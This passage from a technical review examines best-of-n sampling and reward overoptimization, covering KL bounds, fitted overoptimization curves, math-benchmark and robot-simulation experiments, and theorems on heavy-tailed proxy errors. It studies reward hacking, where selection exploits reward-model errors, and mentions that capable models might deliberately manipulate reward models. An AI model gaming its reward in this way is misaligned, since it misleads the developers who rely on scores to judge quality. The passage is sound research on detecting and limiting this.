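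The left side is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. So if $\pi$ stays within the KL budget that $\pi_\lambda$ uses, its expected reward cannot exceed that of $\pi_\lambda$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity to show that if a policy within the budget has an expected reward $\epsilon$ below that of $\pi_\lambda$, its KL divergence from $\pi_\lambda$ is at most $\lambda\epsilon$ nats.

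Best-of-n is itself a tilted policy when the reward is $\log u$, the logarithm of the percentile, because its factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, an exponential tilt with $\lambda = n-1$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that without ties, best-of-n and the tilted policy agree exactly only if the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of $\log u$.

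This also explains why best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, since $\log u$ is close to $u - 1$ near the top of the ranking. In the *BoNBoN* paper, Gui and colleagues found that the gap to the optimum is largest at $n = 2$, where their formulas give best-of-2 a win rate of 66.7% and the optimal policy with the same KL divergence a win rate of 67.6%. This result assumes that scores vary continuously, which is reasonable for long answers but not for one-word ones.

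Best-of-n does somewhat less well if the aim is to raise the average score itself. If the base policy's scores follow a bell curve, the tilted policy with 3.6 nats raises the average by 2.69 standard deviations, and best-of-100 raises it by 2.51, about 93% as much. Mroueh proved that with such scores a KL divergence of $D$ can raise the average by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, so no policy with 3.6 nats could do better than 2.69.

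Yang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy tends to zero as answers get longer. The total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than the length. They assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For answers of $m$ tokens and a budget of $\delta$ nats per token, they set $n = e^{m\delta}$, so the number of samples grows exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer would need about 22,000 samples.

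In real language models, each token depends on the ones before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to models whose next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, with rewards that add up over neighbouring stretches of text. This is much closer to how language models work, but the theorem still doesn't cover the many reward models that score an answer as a whole. Yang and colleagues also compared the policies numerically on random examples, without long answers. For every $n$ up to 1,000, the divergence between the policies stayed below 0.01 nats with more than 1,000 possible answers and below 0.5 nats with fewer than ten.

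These comparisons all treat the score as accurate. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the earlier theory assumes that the proxy reward equals the true reward. Sriraman and Block found that best-of-n remains optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that only sample answers and score them. Earlier work had found it suboptimal for expected reward.

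### What a small KL means for rare harmful answers

Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound could help compliance and risk-management teams guarantee that a deployed model stays close to a safe base policy. That works for common behaviour, because by Pinsker's inequality a KL divergence of 0.02 nats cannot change the probability of any class of answers by more than 10 percentage points. A small KL divergence also rules out near-certain disaster, since making a one-in-a-million answer almost certain requires a divergence of about 13.8 nats.

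Between those extremes, a policy can make a rare disaster much more likely while keeping the same KL divergence. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million disaster could become under any policy that matches best-of-100 on a single measure. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1 under the base policy, and Mroueh's bound on it for best-of-n is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$.

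| Measure | Value for best-of-100 | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 31% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 0.7% |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 100 | 0.01% |

The KL divergence gives the weakest guarantee because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a huge increase for one answer adds little. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that a fixed KL budget lets an action's probability rise from $\delta$ to the order of $1/\log(1/\delta)$. If the disaster's base probability fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, the chance allowed by the KL budget would fall only from 31% to about 15%, while the chance allowed by the cap would fall a millionfold.

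This difference matters in practice. If scores are normally distributed, the base policy produces an answer more than five standard deviations above the mean about three times in ten million. Best-of-100 raises that probability to about three in 100,000. The tilted policy, which has the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, raises it to 1% at the same KL divergence as best-of-100. That is about 36,000 times the base rate. If such extreme scores mostly come from harmful answers that fool the reward model, the tilted policy is far more dangerous than best-of-100.

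A more accurate KL estimate can even make best-of-n look safer than it is. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible answers, where the highest-scoring one has a base probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At $n = 100$ the true KL divergence is only about 1.4 nats, compared with the formula's 3.6, because best-of-n mostly returns the best of the four common answers. But the rare answer is 99.5 times as likely as under the base policy. For a developer worried about that answer, $n$ is a better guide than the KL divergence, which barely reflects the increase.

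## Measured overoptimization curves

The likelihood-ratio cap and the KL divergence describe how far best-of-n moves from the base policy, but not whether the answers improve. To test that, researchers raise n, select answers by proxy reward and measure the true reward of the selected answers. In some experiments the true reward keeps rising, while in others it peaks and then falls even as the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. The peak can come at n = 2 or at several hundred samples, depending on the task and the reward model.

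### A verifier for school mathematics

An early case is *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model and marked each one by whether it reached the correct final answer. They then trained a second model, a verifier, to predict those marks. For each new problem, they sampled a batch of solutions, scored them with the verifier and returned the top one, which is best-of-n with a learned proxy reward. The true reward is easy to measure here because the final answer is either right or wrong.

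With 100 solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 solutions and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They used 100 solutions in most tests, which already gave most of the benefit.

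They also let several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30, or the top 1%, with 3,200. So at large n, the verifier's top-ranked solutions were still good as a group, even though the single highest-scoring one had become a worse choice.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Cobbe and colleagues reported a peak but no general rule for where peaks occur. Gao and colleagues looked for such a rule with their gold reward model. Their main base policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained the proxy models on 90% of those comparisons.

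Sampling a new batch for every value of n would be wasteful, so they drew one large pool of answers per prompt and computed the result for every smaller n from it. Rank the $S$ answers in the pool from lowest to highest proxy reward, and let $r_{(j)}$ be the gold reward of the answer at rank $j$. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

$$\sum_{j=n}^{S} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{S}{n}}\; r_{(j)}.$$

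The fraction is the chance that the answer at rank $j$ wins, which happens when the program draws it and $n-1$ of the $j-1$ answers ranked below it.

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold reward. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and $R$ as the gain in gold reward over the base policy,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first term produces the early rise, and the second produces the later fall. The formula was chosen after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results of new best-of-n runs up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, well. This advance prediction is the best evidence for the formula, because a curve with two free constants can fit many datasets after the fact.

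The formula peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose a reward model's peak is at n = 100. By the formula, best-of-10 achieves 86% of the peak gain, best-of-1,000 achieves 92% and best-of-10,000 achieves 74%. Quality would fall back to the base policy's level at about 5 million samples.

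Choosing an n that is ten times too large loses only 8% of the gain in average gold reward, but it raises the likelihood-ratio cap tenfold. In the worst case, a rare harmful answer becomes ten times as likely, and a developer who watches only the average gold reward might miss this.

### What changes the peak

Larger proxy models were harder to exploit. With the amount of training data fixed, $\beta$ fell smoothly and the peak gold reward rose as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Both constants followed roughly logarithmic trends, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak reward from proxy size.

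More preference data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as much new data raised the gold reward substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues suspected that any two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data, and found weak support for this.

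The size of the base policy mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy wrote better answers before selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and gained less from selection. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that the result extends to much larger models.

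Reinforcement learning followed a different formula:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Each training step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and some of those changes don't affect the reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods.

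Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted against proxy reward. For small gains in proxy reward, best-of-n gave more gold reward, but reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. A penalty on KL divergence during training raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward. The penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

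### How many samples the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. If a policy may use at most $K$ nats of KL divergence and the developer has $M$ comparisons, then

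$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. The first is the $\sqrt{2K}$ limit that Mroueh proved for bell-curve rewards, which holds even for a perfect score. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are relevant to the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other answer. A policy can at best find the top answer among those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

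Aouad and colleagues also built a scheme that gets close to the bound. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair to rank them fully. Its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when both limits are large, so the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of about 1.4.

For best-of-n, $K$ is about $\log n - 1$. Setting it equal to the data limit makes $n$ proportional to $M$ under the upper bound and to $\sqrt{M}$ under the scheme. A developer who collects 100 times as many comparisons could therefore justify 10 to 100 times as many samples. The theory doesn't give the starting value of $n$, because nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model.

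Extra samples bring diminishing benefits. Even when the score measures reward perfectly and rewards are normally distributed, going from best-of-100 to best-of-1,000 raises the expected reward only from 2.51 to 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the bound on hidden harm rises tenfold.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter base policy. They traced the average gold reward under best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the peak of each curve.

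For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a line in $M$. The pattern held for the larger proxies. It also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting.

The experiments show clearly that returns to preference data diminish roughly logarithmically. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically is weaker. A linear fit in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root.

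The theory is also further from practice than the close fit suggests. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalizes to answers outside its training data. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for that generalization. The bound levels off once $K$ passes the data limit, so it doesn't predict a fall. Whether true reward declines beyond that point depends on the errors of the particular reward model. The tests fit the height of each peak but not the n at which it occurs, so the theory's rule for choosing n remains largely untested.

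### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming tasks allow a test without a gold model, because a program can check the selected answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They selected among them with a small open reward model called OASST and counted correct answers:

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
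|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The decline on BIG-Bench Hard is far steeper than any in the Gao curves. With two other small reward models, of about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, performance on GSM8K also rose and then fell.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues got a different result on two of the same benchmarks. They drew 256 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored them with four reward models, including two with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the GSM8K or MATH-500 curves fell by a statistically supported amount. Better reward models probably explain much of the difference, which is consistent with the effect of reward model size that Gao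 and colleagues measured. But the base policies also differed, and a limit of 256 samples would have missed the fall that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400.

Changing the input format was enough to make accuracy fall at large n. When the 8-billion-parameter reward model, Tulu, was given only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and at n = 256 it was 6 percentage points below the peak. When Gui and colleagues masked the question but kept the usual conversation layout, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance, so the missing question doesn't seem to be the whole cause. They point to the changed layout as a likely factor.

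Gui and colleagues also examined a public collection of answers to five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt and scores from 13 reward models. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. All six involved writing Python programs. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by n = 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, and best-of-32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points worse than a single random answer. One of these was Nemotron-340B, so even a large reward model isn't always safe. The other 59 combinations didn't show this problem, but accuracy could still fall at n above 32.

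### Robot actions and a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, deliberately introduced errors into the reward, whereas experiments with learned reward models don't control what the errors are. They tested, entirely in simulation, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each over the next five control steps, and a formula scored the results, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the best-scoring sequence, and the process repeated up to 40 times in an episode.

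Khattar and colleagues put three kinds of error into the simulator that scored the movements. The first was random noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot itself always moved under accurate physics. They ran 60 cases ten times each and counted an episode as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

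Selection still helped a little on average across all 60 cases and the three errors. Going from n = 1 to n = 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completions reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. The faulty simulators gave about half of the accurate simulator's improvement in safe completions but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

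Some cases got much worse as n grew. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completions in the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task where the robot hands over a can of soda, with position noise, completions fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. When the robot had to put down a banana and the simulated arm was too weak, violations rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50.

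Khattar and colleagues say they picked these examples after seeing the results. The soda figures are five successes out of ten against one out of ten. Even if they had chosen the task in advance, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. When they increased the runs per case from 10 to 18, the human-safety decline persisted, but a similar decline in an obstacle-avoidance group weakened. In both groups the predicted reward also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so neither decline is a simple case of the true reward falling while the proxy rises.

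A task with a frying pan fits that description better. With position noise, the average predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 at n = 5 to 0.196 at n = 75, while their reward under accurate physics fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task with this noise, but it always did at n = 75 with an accurate simulator.

The most convincing evidence comes from decisions for which Khattar and colleagues had saved all 75 candidates. They discarded every candidate that the noisy simulator predicted would break a safety rule, then chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. Selecting this way from the first 5 candidates led to 95 unsafe choices, and selecting from all 75 led to 161. Both counts cover the same decisions and use the same saved candidates, so differences between episodes cannot explain the increase. A stricter safety filter based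 on the same predictions would not remove these choices, because the simulator had predicted no violation for any of them.

They also tried drawing a candidate at random with a probability that rises exponentially with its score, a rule known as soft best-of-n. A parameter $\beta$, unrelated to the constant in the Gao formula, controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. The table gives results at n = 75, with the most favourable $\beta$ that Khattar and colleagues report for each error:

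| Simulator error | Safe completions, best-of-75 | Safe completions, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions ($\beta = 2$) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak ($\beta = 16$) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong ($\beta = 8$) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The improvements are modest, and they probably overstate what a developer would get from setting $\beta$ in advance, because $\beta$ is chosen using the results. Each completion rate is also uncertain by about three points either way. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rule was so close to random choice that it lost most of the benefit of selection.

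Two of the soft results exceed the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-75 achieved with an accurate simulator. This may be chance, but even the accurate simulator predicts only five steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the task safely.

Changing the weights of safety and progress had mixed effects. Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights for each type of error and used them with soft selection. In the human-safety group with an arm that was too strong, safe completions at n = 75 rose from 34 of 50 to 43 of 50. Across the 57 held-out cases, the new weights slightly improved results for the arm that was too strong and worsened them for the arm that was too weak. For noisy positions, fitting gave safety a weight of zero, and both completions and violations rose.

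### Gold models and human judgement

A gold reward model only approximates human judgement, and Gao and colleagues warned that reward models tend to make correlated errors. If proxy and gold both overrate long answers, for example, selection will favour long answers and the gold reward will rise along with the proxy. The measured curve will then peak later than a curve based on human judgement, or not peak at all. The gold-model experiments are therefore better evidence about the shape of the curve than about a safe value of n.

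The risk is greatest when the gold and proxy models have a common origin. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter gold model from the Qwen3 family and proxies from the same family, trained on labels derived from the gold model. The paper notes that part of the measured advantage could come from preferences the models inherited from that family. It proposes testing whether the gold model and its version before fine-tuning increasingly agree on the answers of optimized policies. Aouad and colleagues reduced the problem by using a Llama gold model with Qwen3 proxies.

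According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier work on overoptimization used synthetic rewards, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. The paper's more realistic test used GPT-4o to imitate human judges. This removes the shared training labels, but the judge is still a model.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) confirmed with human raters that the fall can happen. They asked labellers to compare summaries from policies optimized to different degrees against an early reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavy optimization the labellers liked them less, even as the reward model's predicted scores kept rising.

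More recent human data cover the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They took one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others as the true reward. Then they gave the items with high proxy ratings exponentially more weight and measured how the average true rating changed. For small KL divergences they proved that

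$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} + B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This is the Gao formula with $A = \alpha$ and $B = -\beta$, derived for exponential weighting instead of fitted to best-of-n data. $A$ equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between proxy and true ratings, times the standard deviation of the true ratings. $B$ depends on how good the items with extreme proxy ratings are, which the correlation doesn't measure.

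Choi and colleagues estimated both constants from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries at 0.1 nats, the average gain in human rating was 0.215 points, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.017. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the average gain was 0.068 and the average error was 0.012.

These are small amounts of selection. Even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats, and of the 2,101 best-of-n results that Choi and colleagues computed, only four were within the range they had checked. Their data therefore support the early rise with human ratings but provide little evidence of where the peak is. A negative $B$ shows that gains are slowing, but isn't enough by itself to predict a fall.

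The newer language-model experiments also used small base policies, with 4 billion parameters for Aouad and colleagues, 3 billion for Yu and colleagues, and 7 billion for the mathematics tests of Gui and colleagues. Applying the curves to current frontier models is a large extrapolation. Gao and colleagues advised caution about this in 2022 because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the formulas might not hold for models that can.

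## Why true quality stops rising or falls

At large n, true quality levels off in some of the measured curves and falls back in others. In a few, it ends below the quality of a single random answer. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the true reward.

### Errors unrelated to quality

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error unrelated to quality, best-of-n selects partly for good answers and partly for errors that happen to raise the proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

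If the true reward follows a bell curve and the proxy has no error, the average gain grows slowly, from 1.54 standard deviations at n = 10 to 3.24 at n = 1,000. If the proxy instead has an independent bell-curve error with the same variance as the true reward, half of each point gained on the proxy is real, which is a case of regressional Goodhart. The proxy's standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the true gain is about 71% of what it was without the error, but it never falls as n increases. Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise could not explain their falling curves, so either the errors had a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was at work.

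A few large errors have a different effect. Suppose a scorer is exact except that it gives an undeserved bonus to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. In one version, the bonus is always ten standard deviations. In another, it varies so widely that the answer with the largest bonus wins, however good or bad it is. The table gives the average true gain in standard deviations.

| n | No error | Bell-curve error | Rare bonus, fixed size | Rare bonus, widely varying size |
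|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

At n = 10,000, a batch contains about ten answers with a bonus. If the bonuses are equal, the best of those ten answers wins, so best-of-n selects for quality again. If the bonuses vary widely, the winner is no better on average than a random answer.

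*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about heavy-tailed errors that covers the last column. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, the average true reward returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, provided that the error is independent of the true reward and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and that the true reward's tail is lighter by a factor that grows faster than the threshold. The paper also proves that the average true reward grows without limit if the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit.

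The fixed bonus meets the conditions of the second theorem, so its gain eventually grows without limit. But the gain first falls from about 2.3 near n = 150 to 0.9 near n = 3,000, and the later growth doesn't help a developer who stops there.

Both theorems are about keeping every answer above a threshold, as a quantilizer does, but they extend to best-of-n. Given the second-highest score in a batch, the winner is a random draw from all the base policy's answers that score higher. Best-of-n is therefore a quantilizer with that score as its threshold, which varies from batch to batch and moves towards the top of the ranking as n grows.

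The same argument proves that independent errors can't make best-of-n's average true reward lower than the base policy's. If the threshold is $t$, an answer with true reward $v$ passes when its error exceeds $t - v$. Better answers need smaller errors to pass, so the answers that pass are on average at least as good as the base policy's. Heavy-tailed errors can still cancel the whole gain.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so a heavier tail doesn't change its choice if the order stays the same. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that, for selection rules in general, rare, extreme scores can dominate the choice. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to ten, which kept their order but made the tails much heavier. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty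 then raised the score of a stronger reward model at first and later lowered it sharply. Best-of-n would have picked the same answers before and after the change. For the same reason, capping or compressing extreme scores can help in reinforcement learning but changes best-of-n's choice only where it creates ties.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the chance that a score exceeds $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$, best-of-n raises the average score by at most order $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe failures possible under a KL penalty. But their bound applies to the proxy reward, and the true gain can still vanish even if the proxy reward grows slowly.

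### Errors that favour bad answers

For best-of-n to end up worse than a random answer, the highest-scoring answers must be worse than average. That requires the error to depend on quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible answers:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
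| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common answers and badly wrong about the two rare ones. The average true reward is 0.31 at n = 1 and peaks at 0.68 at n = 8, when best-of-n selects answer c more than half the time. It falls below its starting value at about n = 90 and approaches 0.10 as n grows and best-of-n selects answer e almost every time. Under the base policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.93, so the proxy would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

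This can happen even when the errors are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality. The true reward follows a standard bell curve. Answers within one standard deviation of the mean receive a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all others exactly. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error. The true gain tends to one standard deviation, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because mediocre answers near the upper edge of the range need the smallest errors to score highly. With independent errors, the gain would grow without limit. If the errors instead affect only answers at least one standard deviation below the mean, the gain tends to minus one standard deviation, so best-of-n can do worse than no selection even when the proxy is unbiased and its errors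 are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 answers from Meta's open model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at about 13 nats of KL divergence, far less than ordinary selection could gain at the same divergence.

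This is only moderate evidence against heavy-tailed errors, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error. If the errors in the models that Gao and colleagues used were also light-tailed, something else must explain the falling curves. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between error and true quality, meaning that answers that exploit the reward model's errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

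They suggest that it might be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people want. Yu and colleagues use a theoretical model that comes close to this. In it, the true reward depends only on certain features of an answer, and the proxy scores those features correctly but may score unfamiliar ones arbitrarily. If the two sets of features vary independently, the error is independent of quality, so selection may fail to improve true quality but can't push it below its starting level. True quality can fall below that level only if the unfamiliar features that raise the score are more common in bad answers.

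### How many turning points the curve can have

Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile $u$. Since best-of-n's percentile has density $n\,u^{n-1}$, its expected true reward is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues concerns the shape of $f$. It states that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, $f$ either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four regimes, which they identify by the slope of $r$ at the bottom and top of the ranking:

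| Regime | True reward as n grows | Slope of $r$ at the bottom | Slope of $r$ at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Positive or zero | Positive or zero |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Positive | Negative |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Negative | Positive |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Negative or zero | Negative or zero |

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Take $r(u) = u - u^{10} + 0.5\,u^{100}$, which meets all its conditions and has a positive slope at both ends. The average of $u^k$ under best-of-n is $n/(n+k)$, so

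$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{0.5\,n}{n+100}.$$

This rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 near n = 54 and then climbs towards 0.5. According to the table, it should improve steadily. The proof fails because it applies a classical theorem about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with n.

A weaker version does hold. If $r$ is smooth, integrating by parts and differentiating gives

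$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^n \log\frac{1}{u}\,du.$$

The slope of the curve at n is thus a weighted sum of the slopes of $r$, with the most weight near the percentile $1 - 1/n$. At n = 100, whether more samples help therefore depends mostly on whether the true reward is still rising with the score around the 99th percentile. The classical theorem applies to this form and implies that $f$ has no more turning points than $r$. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds whenever $r$ has at most one turning point, for example when a proxy is reliable up to some percentile and gets steadily worse above it.

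They built such a case from 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy score rose. Under best-of-n, the true reward rose and then fell, as the theorem predicts.

The slope at the bottom of the ranking is also a poor guide in practice, because it describes what happens as n approaches zero, and nobody can draw fewer than one sample. With $r(u) = 1 + 0.7u - u^2$, the slopes indicate reward hacking, but the average true reward already falls from 1.02 at n = 1 to 0.97 at n = 2. Whether a second sample helps depends on the whole ranking, since

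$$f(2) - f(1) = 2\operatorname{Cov}\big(r(u), u\big).$$

If true reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated over ordinary answers, best-of-2 beats a single sample on average. But we can infer almost nothing from that correlation about best-of-1,000, which depends mostly on the answers in the top 0.1% by proxy score.

Steady improvement is one of the four regimes in Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't require $r$ to slope downwards at the top. However, they call the result the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and their abstract describes the rise and fall as an inevitable property of methods such as best-of-n. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong without changing the ranking, so more samples never reduce the expected true reward. Whether a particular reward model produces a decline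 depends on its highest-scoring answers and has to be tested empirically.

### Coverage and the cost of errors

Since developers rarely know $r$, a bound that needs less information would be useful. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive one from two quantities. The reward model's error is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(\text{proxy reward} - \text{true reward})^2\big],$$

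the average squared error on the base policy's own answers. The other quantity measures coverage, which is how much probability the base policy already gives to the good answers one hopes to find. For a better policy $\pi^*$ that serves as the target, the coverage coefficient is

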